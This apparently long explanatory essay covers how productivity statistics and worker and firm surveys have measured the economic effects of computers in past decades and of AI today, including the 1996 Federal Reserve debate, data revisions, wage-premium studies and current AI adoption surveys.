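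David expected computers to follow the same slow course as electricity. Triplett doubted that electricity was a good guide and quoted the historian Joel Mokyr's warning that analogies are especially dangerous when applied to technology. The argument was also hard to test at the time, because productivity growth would be weak whether large gains were on their way or never coming.

Productivity did accelerate around 1995, 44 years after the Census Bureau took delivery of Univac I. The delay seems to fit David's comparison when counted from that delivery, but it is only ten or fifteen years when counted from the spread of personal computers in the 1980s. The comparison also does not explain why productivity growth slowed in 1973.

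### The Federal Reserve in 1996

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raises interest rates when it expects the economy to overheat. Productivity matters to this decision because it helps determine how fast the economy can grow without pushing up inflation. In mid-1996, unemployment was falling from about 5.5 percent, and the bank's staff thought inflation would rise if unemployment went much lower. With official productivity growth weak, the figures made a strong case for raising rates.

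Alan Greenspan, the chairman, thought the productivity figures were wrong. His argument rested on labor costs:

growth in labor cost per unit of output ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity

Wages were rising faster but prices were not, and profits were healthy. In September 1996 he told the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, that this made sense only if productivity was rising "a lot faster than our statistics indicate." *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s* (Wolman 2026) quotes the remark from the committee's transcripts. In 1998, hourly pay at nonfinancial corporations rose by 4.0 percent, but productivity rose by 3.8 percent, so labor cost per unit of output rose by only 0.2 percent.

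Greenspan had been suspicious of the official figures for years. In December 1995 he called the data "lousy" and cited David's work on electric power. He also heard from company executives that computers were changing how their businesses worked. In 1996 he asked two of the bank's economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the figures. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades, a decline few people believed was real.

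Anderson and Kliesen (2010), in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*, point out that Corrado and Slifman did not find an acceleration in productivity growth. Corrado and Slifman had good evidence that the figures had long been too low, but a long-standing error could not explain the slowdown or show that growth had recently sped up.

A substantial minority of members wanted higher rates, but Greenspan persuaded the committee to leave its main rate at 5.25 percent. Unemployment then fell to 4.7 percent by December 1997, while inflation excluding food and energy drifted lower, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

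The committee raised its rate by a quarter of a point in March 1997 and did not cut rates as inflation fell. Its inflation-adjusted rate rose to about 3 percent that year, comparable to the peak during its previous campaign against inflation. The episode has nonetheless become a famous example of a policymaker seeing past bad data.

Al Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, argued that interest rates should rise even if Greenspan was right about productivity. People who expect higher incomes want to spend some of the money now, and companies want to build capacity at once. Demand therefore exceeds supply until the extra output arrives. The Fed's policy committee started raising rates in June 1999 and eventually raised them by 1.75 percentage points.

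The staff also had good reason to be skeptical. In the 1980s, Greenspan's predecessor Paul Volcker and other committee members had made much the same case, citing a boom in electronics and poor data on services. The staff kept its estimate of long-run productivity growth between 1 and 1.5 percent. Anderson and Kliesen note that by 2010, after many revisions, the figure for the decade was 1.4 percent. Stories from businesses and doubts about service statistics had therefore misled people in the 1980s, though similar evidence led to the right conclusion in the 1990s.

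### What the revisions changed

FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares three data vintages for the same years:

| Date of the data | Average labor productivity growth, 1989–95 |
|---|---|
| September 1996 | 0.89% |
| February 2000 | 1.40% |
| June 2026 | 1.51% |

The figures available to Greenspan in September 1996 missed about two-fifths of the growth that the current series records. Most of the correction came by February 2000, after BEA began counting software as investment and made other changes.

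For the months that mattered most to the committee, the revisions even reversed the trend in productivity growth. The first published figures showed four-quarter growth slowing from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later, while the revised figures showed it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent.

The slowdown remained after the revisions. Even the latest estimate of productivity growth for 1989–95 is only about half the rate for 1948–73. The productivity boom people remember came after 1995. Wolman reports that productivity at nonfinancial corporations grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1971 to 1995, then by 3.1 percent a year over the next four years.

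Economists later used growth accounting to explain the boom. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, summarize two well-known sets of estimates, one by Oliner and Sichel and the other by Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Stiroh. Both attributed about three-fifths of the acceleration in labor productivity to workers having more capital, and about 80 percent of that to information and communications technology. They credited about half of the remainder to the technology industries' own rising productivity, especially in making semiconductors. Altogether, information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration:

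(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.68

The split depends on uncertain price indexes for technology. If the indexes were wrong, the estimated share of the boom due to investment in computers would be too high or too low. Still, these results fit Oliner and Sichel's earlier work. Computers contributed little while they were a small part of the capital stock, and more once firms had bought many of them.

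Faster productivity growth did not lead to mass unemployment. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in 2000 because demand for goods and services grew fast enough to employ people even as each hour of work produced more.

### Did automation empty the factories?

Factory employment fell sharply in the 2000s, while official figures showed manufacturing output holding up well. Because fewer workers seemed to be making more goods, people concluded that machines had replaced the rest.

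Susan Houseman, Timothy Bartik and Timothy Sturgeon challenged this in *Measuring Manufacturing* (2014). They argued that the computer and electronics industries accounted for most of the strong output growth. Real output of computers and semiconductors grew rapidly because their quality-adjusted prices were falling quickly, which made the whole sector look healthier than most of it was.

A hypothetical example shows how a small industry can have this effect:

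| | Share of manufacturing output | Growth in real output |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 10% | 25% |
| All other manufacturing | 90% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | about 3% |

If factory employment fell by 2 percent in the same year, output per worker would rise by about 5 percent for the sector as a whole, even though output hardly grew in 90 percent of manufacturing. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that factories everywhere were automating rapidly.

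Rising productivity in the computer industry also doesn't necessarily mean that machines are replacing its workers. Suppose 100 people assemble 50,000 computers a year. The next year, engineers design better chips, and the same 100 people assemble 50,000 computers that are each 30 percent more powerful. Real output per worker rises by 30 percent, but the assembly line hasn't changed and nobody has lost a job.

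Imports can raise measured productivity too. Suppose two factories have 100 workers each, and one makes 200 units while the other makes 100. Average output is 1.5 units per worker. If foreign competition closes the less productive factory, the average rises to 2 units. The statistics show 100 fewer jobs and a 33 percent rise in productivity, as they might if robots had replaced the workers.

Automation could still have been a major cause of job losses. The growth in computing power was real, and leaving out the fastest-growing industry would lower average growth in any part of the economy. More importantly, automation can cut jobs in an industry whose output is barely growing. If output per worker rises by 2.5 percent a year and customers buy only 0.5 percent more, employment falls by about 2 percent a year. Slow output growth is what one would expect if an industry is automating and its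 customers already have most of what they want.

Houseman and her coauthors therefore had a stronger case that the total did not prove automation was to blame than for any particular split between automation and imports. To work out the split, researchers would need to know which factories adopted machines, which faced competition from imports, and how employment changed at each.

More recent figures give another reason to be cautious about using productivity to gauge automation. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), manufacturing productivity has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since early 1987, but by only 0.1 percent a year between late 2007 and late 2019 and 0.5 percent a year since then. These rates imply growth of nearly 4 percent a year from 1987 to 2007. If productivity were a good gauge of automation, factories would have automated rapidly for twenty years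 and then almost stopped.

### Productivity in the age of AI

American productivity growth has picked up again. BLS reported in September 2026 that output per hour outside farming had grown by 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between late 2007 and late 2019. The recent rate equals the average since 1947.

The timing of the recent productivity growth fits poorly with AI as the cause. Quarterly rates that BLS published in 2026 imply that productivity grew by about 3.5 percent over the four quarters of 2023, 2.2 percent over 2024 and 2.5 percent over 2025. Growth was fastest in 2023, the first full year after the launch of ChatGPT, when few firms had had time to reorganize around it. Some of the improvement since 2019 also came before ChatGPT existed.

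The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* notes that most studies of the whole economy have found limited evidence that AI is affecting productivity. Even firms that find the technology useful report few transformative gains. In a speech published in February, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr returned to the comparison with electric power (Federal Reserve, 2026). He argued that firms would need to retrain workers, develop new practices and pay for experiments before they got the full benefit of AI.

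*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, provides some direct evidence that adopting AI lowered manufacturers' productivity and profits at first, especially at older businesses. It used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, if they survived. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because the line dips before it climbs.

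These results concern industrial uses of AI before ChatGPT, such as systems that help run production lines, so they may not apply to chatbots or AI agents. But the adopting firms also reduced their workforces. Jobs can therefore disappear while productivity is falling, so weak productivity figures do not prove that AI isn't displacing workers.

Growth accounting suggests that AI could affect the national figures sooner than computers did, if firms adopt it quickly enough. If AI earned 1 percent of income, as computers did in the earlier example, but the amount in use grew by 50 percent a year instead of 20, it would add half a percentage point to annual growth.

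Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chairman, has made an argument like Greenspan's, that AI could let the economy grow faster without worsening inflation, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. In November 2026 he also warned that AI could lead to widespread job losses, or to a stock market fall if investments disappoint. In the mid-1990s Greenspan detected a boom that few others had noticed, whereas business leaders now widely take an AI boom for granted, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). By Broaddus's reasoning, this strengthens the case for higher rates, because people who expect a boom start spending before it arrives.

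### What one quarter's figure can support

Quarterly productivity figures change a good deal after their first release. BLS first put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent, then cut it to 1.8 percent, as RTTNews reported, and later to 1.6 percent. In December 2026 it raised its figure for the third quarter from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The table compares earlier and later figures for four quarters, all at annual rates:

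| Quarter | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The revision to the third quarter followed an increase in estimated GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Reuters suggested that the surge in productivity could explain why employers were adding few jobs while the economy grew quickly. That may be right, but productivity is output per hour, so measured productivity rises whenever estimated output grows faster than estimated hours, whether the cause is AI, a shift toward industries that need few workers, or an error in one of the estimates.

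Errors in the count of hours can be just as important. Early in 2026, BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025, while leaving output unchanged. This raised estimated average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

Averaging over longer periods smooths out quarterly swings, but the averages can still change when statisticians revise their methods. The current series puts growth in 1989–95 about 0.6 percentage points a year above the 1996 figure. That difference is as large as the improvement in productivity growth since 2019.

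A first release can therefore support a statement such as "BLS currently estimates that output per hour rose by about 2 percent over the past year." It can't show that AI caused the rise, and it is a poor way to detect job losses. Suppose AI took over 0.3 percent of the hours worked in the country and output stayed the same. In a labor force of about 170 million, that would be the work of roughly half a million people, but it would raise productivity by only 0.3 percent. The December revision changed the past year's growth rate by the same amount, from 2.1 to 2.4 percent.

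## Asking workers about computers, and now about AI

Unlike productivity figures, a household survey can show who uses a new technology at work, because interviewers can ask people directly. The Census Bureau first added questions about computer use to the Current Population Survey (CPS) in October 1984, and last asked about use at work in October 2003. The answers led to a long dispute over whether computers raised people's pay, and it is similarly hard to tell from today's surveys whether AI raises the pay of people who use it.

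### The computer supplements

Before 1984 nobody knew how many Americans used computers. Some manufacturers estimated how many machines they sold, but there was no total for the market (Kominski 1988, *Computer Use in the United States*). Sales figures also couldn't show how many people used each machine, or whether it had gone to a home or an office.

The National Center for Education Statistics, the federal agency that collects data on schools, sponsored the 1984 questions. Much of Kominski's report therefore concerns children, 30 percent of whom used a computer at home or at school. It describes what people did with their home computers and how many days a week they used them, but gives no such detail for computers at work. It also gives the first national estimate of computer use at work, 24.2 million people, or 24.6 percent of employed adults, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage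 point. The Census Bureau published the report in March 1988, 41 months after the interviews.

By October 1989 the share had reached 36.8 percent, an average increase of about 2.4 percentage points a year. There was no survey in between, so we don't know whether growth was steady. The Census Bureau asked about computers again in 1993, 1997, 2000, 2001 and 2003. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002), published 13 months after the interviews, put the share at 53.5 percent in September 2001.

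The main question about computers in the 2001 Current Population Survey (CPS) was "Do you use a computer at your main job?" Interviewers then read a list of uses, such as word processing and spreadsheets, to people who said yes. In the 1980s, interviewers had counted only hands-on use of a machine with a keyboard, so a manager who read printouts from a mainframe did not count as a computer user. One member of a household usually answers the CPS for everyone in it, and may not know what the others do at work.

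The supplements were good at showing who used computers. In 2001, about 80 percent of managers and professionals did, compared with 19.5 percent of machine operators and laborers. Women were more likely than men to use one (59.9 percent versus 47.9 percent), largely because more of them worked in offices.

The surveys were less good at showing change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics limited its 2001 release to that year's data because the rounds were hard to compare. For example, the 1984 figure covers workers aged 18 and over, while the 2001 figure starts at 16. Leaving out everyone under 20 would raise the 2001 share from 53.5 to 55.1 percent.

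The questions about computers at work stopped after 2003. The 2007 and 2009 rounds covered only the Internet and broadband, according to the Census Bureau's *About Computer and Internet Usage*. Questions about computers returned in 2010, and since 2013 the American Community Survey, a much larger household survey, has included questions about computers and the Internet every year, but these concern what people have at home.

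The Census Bureau gives no reason for the change, but a plausible one is that the agencies most interested in the data cared more about Internet access than about work. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, published its analysis of the 2001 round eight months before the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published the figures on work. A yes-or-no question had also become less informative, since three-quarters of clerical workers already answered yes.

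### Did computers raise pay?

Because these questions were part of the CPS, researchers could compare the answers with each person's pay, schooling and occupation. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, did this for 1984 and 1989. Interviewers ask only a quarter of CPS households about pay in any month, which left about 13,000 workers in each year. Krueger estimated a regression of this form:

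ln(hourly wage) = a + b × (uses a computer at work) + effects of schooling, experience and other characteristics + error

The coefficient b measures how much more computer users earned than other workers with the same recorded characteristics. In 1989 users earned about 38 percent more before any adjustment. The gap fell to 21 percent among workers with similar schooling, experience and other characteristics, and to 18 percent when Krueger also adjusted for broad occupation. He then tried to correct for differences that the CPS does not record, partly with another survey that included test scores. He concluded that using a computer raised pay by 10 to 15 percent.

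This finding mattered because the pay gap between more and less educated workers had widened in the 1980s, and educated workers were the most likely to use computers. Krueger calculated that the spread of computers could explain one-third to one-half of the increase in the financial return to education between 1984 and 1989. The finding also suggested that teaching people to use computers would raise their pay.

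DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, tested this interpretation with German data. Surveys in 1979, 1985–86 and 1991–92 had each asked roughly 20,000 workers which tools they used on the job. DiNardo and Pischke ran a similar regression for computers and got a similar result, then ran it for other tools. The table gives the results for 1991–92, converted to percentages.

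| Used or did at work | Difference in hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Computer | +19% |
| Sat down to work | +16% |
| Telephone | +15% |
| Calculator | +14% |
| Pen or pencil | +14% |
| Hand tool, such as a hammer | −9% |

Almost everyone can use a pencil, so that skill does not explain why people who use one at work earn 14 percent more. These people tend to have better-paid jobs, or skills that employers value and surveys do not record. The same could be true of people who use computers.

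A hypothetical office shows how this happens. It has 100 clerks of the same age and schooling. Fifty are careful and earn $12 an hour, and the other 50 make more mistakes and earn $10. The office buys 50 computers and gives 40 of them to careful clerks. Nobody's pay changes.

computer users: (40 × $12 + 10 × $10) ÷ 50 = $11.60

other clerks: (10 × $12 + 40 × $10) ÷ 50 = $10.40

Users earn about 12 percent more although the computers have had no effect on pay. The survey records age and schooling but not carefulness, so the regression attributes the whole gap to computers. In general,

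measured premium = effect of the tool + pay gap that would have existed without it

A single cross-section, a survey taken at one time, can't separate the effect of computers on pay from pay differences that already existed. A second cross-section five years later doesn't help, because it covers different people. Researchers need to know what the same workers earned before they began using computers. Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz had such data for France, and reported in *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection* (1999) that most of the pay gap existed before workers began using the new technology.

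Computers may still have raised pay, despite the pencil result. In Germany the pay premium for using computers rose from about 12 percent in 1979 to 19 percent in 1991–92, while the premium for using pencils hardly changed. The computer premium may have risen because computer skills became more valuable or because the mix of people using computers changed. Krueger's 10 to 15 percent is probably an upper estimate of the effect on pay.

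### How many workers use AI?

This time, researchers outside the statistical agencies started measuring first. Since August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have tracked workers' use of generative AI, which produces text, images or other media on request. Their online Real-Time Population Survey covers people aged 18 to 64 and copies core parts of the CPS. It runs every quarter and typically gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026).

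The survey asks employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports that the share answering yes rose from 33.3 percent in August 2024 to 45.2 percent in May 2026. But Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents the same survey, gives 40.5 percent for August 2026.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain a fall of 4.7 points. If each round included 4,000 employed respondents, sampling error would produce a difference larger than 1.8 points only about one time in ten. Weighting an online sample widens that margin, but probably not enough to account for the fall. Some workers may have stopped using AI, or the August sample may have differed in ways that the weights did not correct. Results from the next round should help distinguish between these explanations.

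Combining the survey's earlier figures with its current series would exaggerate the growth in generative AI use at work. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, estimated that in late 2024, 23 percent of workers had used it for work in the previous week. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the series now available starts at 28.2 percent for the third quarter of that year and reaches 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

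Gallup, the polling company, asks a different question: "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role?" The answers range from "daily" to "never" (eMarketer, *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025*, 2025). Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, and more than 23,000 employees answered in August 2025. The survey covers people who work for organizations. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* counts anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year as a user, and by that definition 53 percent were users in August 2026.

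The Census Bureau now also collects data from households through an online survey, the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey. In March 2026 it asked workers whether they had used AI on the job for any of 11 tasks. The survey's description of AI included machine learning and voice recognition, so it covered more than generative AI. The bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of the tasks. Of those, 24 percent had used it every day in the last week, 46 percent on some days and 30 percent not at all.

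A fourth survey, from Northeastern University, covered 20,275 workers in summer 2026. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) counts people who use AI for work at least once a month. The online sample was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population.

| Survey | Date | What counts as use | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | Has used AI for any of 11 job tasks | 55% |
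| Gallup | August 2026 | AI at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Northeastern | Summer 2026 | AI at least monthly | 45% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | August 2026 | Generative AI, no period stated | 40.5% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Spring 2026 | Generative AI in the last week | 39.2% |
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | AI in the last week | About 38% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | AI at least a few times a week | 32% |
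| Gallup | August 2026 | AI daily | 16% |
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | AI every day in the last week | About 13% |

Much of the difference between the headline rates comes from how often someone must use AI to count as a user. The Census Bureau and the Real-Time Population Survey get almost the same rate when they ask about use in the last week, even though they define AI differently. A recent, fixed period also makes the question easier to answer. Without one, someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 could reasonably answer either yes or no when asked whether she uses AI for her job.

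The Census Bureau changed its questions between rounds. In June 2025 it found that 57 percent of adults lived in a household where someone had used AI in the previous two months (USAFacts, *How many Americans are using AI*, 2026). That figure includes uses such as a teenager's homework, which the March 2026 figure of 55 percent of workers leaves out, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that AI use had stalled. The Bureau released the June data ten months after collecting them, in *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026), and the March data after about five months.

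In September 2026 Statistics Canada added a supplement on AI to its main labor survey, the monthly Labour Force Survey, as the United States did with computers. The questionnaire, published as Statistics Canada's *Labour Market Indicators* (2026), asks whether people used generative AI or several other technologies in their main job in the last 12 months. Users then say how often they use generative AI now and for what proportion of their tasks. Non-users can give reasons, such as company policy or a lack of skills. The supplement is more useful than a stand-alone poll because the survey also collects official employment data on the same people. But the 12-month question will count people who tried AI only once, and one member of each household answers for everyone in it.

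In the tracker's comparison with computers, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. The comparison relies on the CPS supplements, which have a gap between 1989 and 1993, when computers were approaching that level. The result also depends on counting from the arrival of the personal computer in the early 1980s, decades after the first office mainframes. And workers can use a free chatbot on a computer they already have, while in the 1980s their employers usually had to buy the machine.

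These adoption rates don't show whether AI is displacing workers, and job losses can even raise them. Suppose 40 of 100 workers use AI, and employers lay off ten of the other 60 because their colleagues can now do the work. The adoption rate rises from 40 to 44 percent, although nobody has started using AI, because the ten who were laid off are no longer among the workers surveyed.

The Census Bureau's two-weekly survey of firms gives a lower rate, about 18 percent at the end of 2025. Allen explains that the rate is lower partly because the survey counts every firm equally, and most firms are small while most people work for large ones.

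### How much time does AI save?

The computer supplements never measured how much time computers saved. The Real-Time Population Survey asks people who used generative AI for their job last week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. From these answers, and counting non-users as saving no time, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that AI saved 1.4 percent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent in spring 2026. The August 2026 figure is 2.1 percent, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users.

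The Census Bureau asked a similar question in March 2026. Among people who had used AI in the last week:

| Extra time they would have needed without AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |
| None | 10% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |

These answers imply that the average user saved roughly 1.8 hours, if we take the middle of each range, count "more than four hours" as five, and assume that people who lost time lost an hour. About 38 percent of workers had used AI that week, so the saving was roughly 0.7 hour per worker, or 1.8 percent of a 40-hour week. The estimate depends heavily on the 15 percent of users in the top group, because their answer has no upper limit. If they saved ten hours instead of five, the figure would be 2.5 percent.

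Lazer and colleagues found that 9 percent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and that these workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. This concentration matters for jobs because if five people on one team each save eight hours a week, their manager could do the same work with four. If the same 40 hours were spread across 40 people in different offices, no employer would have a spare worker.

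Whether that happens depends on what employers do with the time. Lazer and colleagues found that 66 percent of workers said their employer had come to expect more work in workplaces where almost everyone used AI, compared with 25 percent where only a few people did. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users also say they spend less time searching and writing than before, though for most of them the work needs as much mental effort and collaboration as it did.

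If workers had turned all the time they reported saving into equally valuable output, the increase in savings between late 2024 and spring 2026 would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That is probably an overestimate. Respondents are guessing how long the work would have taken without AI, and some of it might not have been worth doing without AI. A report written an hour faster may also take longer to read if it contains more mistakes.

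### Who chooses to use AI?

Comparing AI users with everyone else raises the same problem as comparing people who use pencils with those who don't. Jones (2026) points out in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already. If they are paid more or lose their jobs less often, AI may not be the reason.

Statistical adjustments may help even less than they did with computers. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) draws on nearly 14,000 responses to the Real-Time Population Survey. Some workers used AI for many more tasks than others who did similar work, and age, education and sex explained little of the difference. Experience with AI seemed to matter more, since people who had used it for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. A regression that controls for occupation and schooling would still compare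 people who differ in curiosity, confidence or freedom to experiment.

Even so, some descriptions of survey results assume a cause. Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of widespread adoption, because employees whose managers actively support AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. Managers may well encourage people to use AI, but they may also support it most where it is already useful, as in a software team. Similarly, Lazer and colleagues found that 83 percent of AI users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of other users. Training may explain some of that gap, but employers may also be training the people whose work suits AI best.

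### AI in a time diary

In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) requested comments on its plan to add AI questions to the American Time Use Survey, which would connect AI use to a record of what people did during a day. The survey's interviewers phone one person from a household that has recently finished its CPS interviews and go through the previous day, activity by activity. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the new questions would run for two years from January 2027. In July the bureau still needed approval from the White House budget office.

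The questions would cover whether people have used AI tools, what for, how use differs between groups and occupations, and how it relates to time spent on work, housework, education and leisure. According to the notice, as quoted by FedScoop, no other federal survey links AI use to a continuous 24-hour record. Researchers could use such a record to see, for example, whether AI users work shorter days or spend as long at work as everyone else, which the surveys of time savings cannot show.

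The diary itself will probably miss much AI use. People describe their day in activities such as "working" or "making dinner", and may not mention half a minute with a chatbot. The results will therefore depend on how the extra questions are worded. The sample of several thousand people a year is also small, so it will provide little information about any one occupation.

The BLS usually publishes a year's time-use results the following summer. On that schedule, the first full year of AI data would appear in mid-2028, more than five years after the launch of ChatGPT. Each person reports on only one day. Researchers will be able to look back at the person's earlier CPS answers, but the survey has no follow-up interview to show whether someone who used AI in 2027 still had the same job a year later.

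## Asking firms whether they use a technology

A survey of firms, unlike a survey of workers, can link a technology to the business that decides whom to employ. In 1988 the Census Bureau began asking factories, but no other businesses, which advanced technologies they used.

### Seventeen technologies on the factory floor

The U.S. Census Bureau gave manufacturers a list of 17 technologies, including computer-controlled machine tools, computer-aided design and local computer networks, and managers ticked the ones their plant used or planned to use. According to the Bureau's *Manufacturing Technology Survey*, the sample was 10,526 plants and the results came out within 6 to 12 months. The Bureau then ran a separate round on the costs and benefits of the technologies and the obstacles to adopting them, before repeating the original survey in 1993.

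The law required plants to answer, and the survey listed specific machines, so managers did not have to decide what counted as advanced technology. Because the 1993 survey repeated the 1988 questions and some plants took part in both, researchers could see how individual plants had changed.

In *The Effect of Technology Use on Productivity Growth*, McGuckin, Streitwieser and Doms (1996) found that the average plant had added or dropped about four technologies, for a net gain of less than one. Plants were trying out technologies and abandoning some of them, which a comparison of national adoption rates at two dates would not have shown. Plants that used more of the technologies were more productive, but mainly because productive plants were more likely to adopt them.

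Doms, Dunne and Troske reached a similar conclusion about workers in *Workers, Wages, and Technology* (1997), which linked the survey to records of plants' employees. Plants that used many of the technologies had better-educated workers and paid higher wages. But the skills of a plant's workforce changed little when it adopted more technology. These plants already had more skilled workers beforehand, just as French computer users had earned more before they used computers.

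In 1999 the Census Bureau added a supplement on computer networks to its annual survey of manufacturers. Atrostic and Nguyen found that labor productivity was about 5 percent higher in plants with networks, after adjusting for other inputs and plant characteristics. The Bureau ran the supplement only once, so the data could not show how a plant's productivity changed after it installed a network.

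### The offices nobody asked

The 1988 and 1993 surveys covered only plants with at least 20 employees in selected industries, such as metal products, electronics and transportation equipment. The Defense Department paid part of the cost and used the results to track the spread of technology among manufacturers, which may explain why the surveys covered these plants.

The factory surveys left out the service industries that bought most of the computers. They could show whether a machine shop had computer-controlled lathes, but not whether an insurer used computers to process claims or a wholesaler used them to prepare invoices.

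This gap made the debate over Solow's remark harder to settle. Researchers could compare the output of factories that used a technology with that of factories that didn't. For banks and insurance companies, statisticians measured output badly and had no comparable survey of which firms used computers and for what. The Current Population Survey (CPS) showed that many clerks used computers, but not whether their employers needed fewer clerks as a result.

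### A large survey that arrives late

The Census Bureau now has a team of researchers that looks for new technologies worth measuring, and its AI questions cover nearly the whole economy outside farming. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a presentation on the Bureau's work, Ron Jarmin judged that the Bureau was in much better shape than in 1999.

The Annual Business Survey has a large sample, and its long questionnaire has room for detailed questions, which the Census Bureau tests carefully. The 2018 and 2021 surveys asked about AI-related technologies such as machine learning and machine vision, and the 2019 and 2023 surveys asked about AI itself. Goldschlag reports that 3 to 6 percent of firms used AI in the early rounds and about 6 percent in the 2023 survey.

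The 2023 survey asked about the years 2020 to 2022, and the Bureau released the results in fall 2024. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so the newest figure available almost two years later measured how many firms used AI before nearly any of them had tried a chatbot.

The Bureau also planned to ask about spending on AI in the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The answers would supply some of the data missing from the national accounts, but as of mid-2026 the survey's latest available results were for 2023.

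### The same question every two weeks

The U.S. Census Bureau developed the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) from a survey it had created to follow small businesses through the COVID-19 pandemic. The BTOS sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six panels. The Bureau surveys a different panel every two weeks, so it surveys each business every 12 weeks for a year. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025) puts the average response time at nine minutes. The survey excludes farms and businesses with no employees.

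In September 2023 the Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expected to use it in the next six months. Firms have predicted their own use well. Around the end of 2025, 22 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and between late May and late July 2026, 21 to 22 percent reported using it.

Consecutive survey rounds question different firms, which can make a trend appear to reverse when it hasn't. The national rate of AI use fell from 18.9 percent in late January 2026 to 17.5 percent in early February, according to Kent Applied. But the firms surveyed in early February had reported a rate of 17.3 percent when the Bureau last questioned them 12 weeks earlier, so their own rate had risen slightly.

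In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data that appeared to show large companies using less AI. Willison updated the chart a year later. When Apollo made it, about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI. After the survey switched to a broader question, the share was about 30 percent by February 2026 and 41 percent by early October. The change of question accounts for much of the jump between 2025 and 2026, but not for the rise during 2026.

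The sample also becomes small when researchers divide it into groups, such as states. About 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025, or an average of 400 per state. If a quarter of firms used AI, the estimate for an average state would be off by more than 4.2 percentage points about one time in twenty by chance alone. The Bureau also withholds figures that might reveal a firm's answers, and Goldschlag found that about 28 percent of the state-level data were missing for this reason.

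Nonresponse may cause larger errors. Suppose that 18,000 out of 100,000 firms use AI, and that 15 percent of them reply to the survey, compared with 10 percent of the others:

AI users who reply: 18,000 × 0.15 = 2,700

others who reply: 82,000 × 0.10 = 8,200

measured adoption rate: 2,700 ÷ 10,900 = 24.8%

The true rate is 18 percent. The U.S. Census Bureau adjusts its weights for nonresponse, but it can't adjust for firms' interest in AI, which it doesn't observe. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* explains that it also publishes the answers too quickly to edit them for errors.

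### What "producing goods or services" left out

The U.S. Census Bureau originally asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". Allen explains that the Bureau chose conservative wording to capture significant uses of AI. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts these uses with simple tasks such as drafting emails. But the wording also seemed to exclude a furniture maker that used AI for advertising and bookkeeping.

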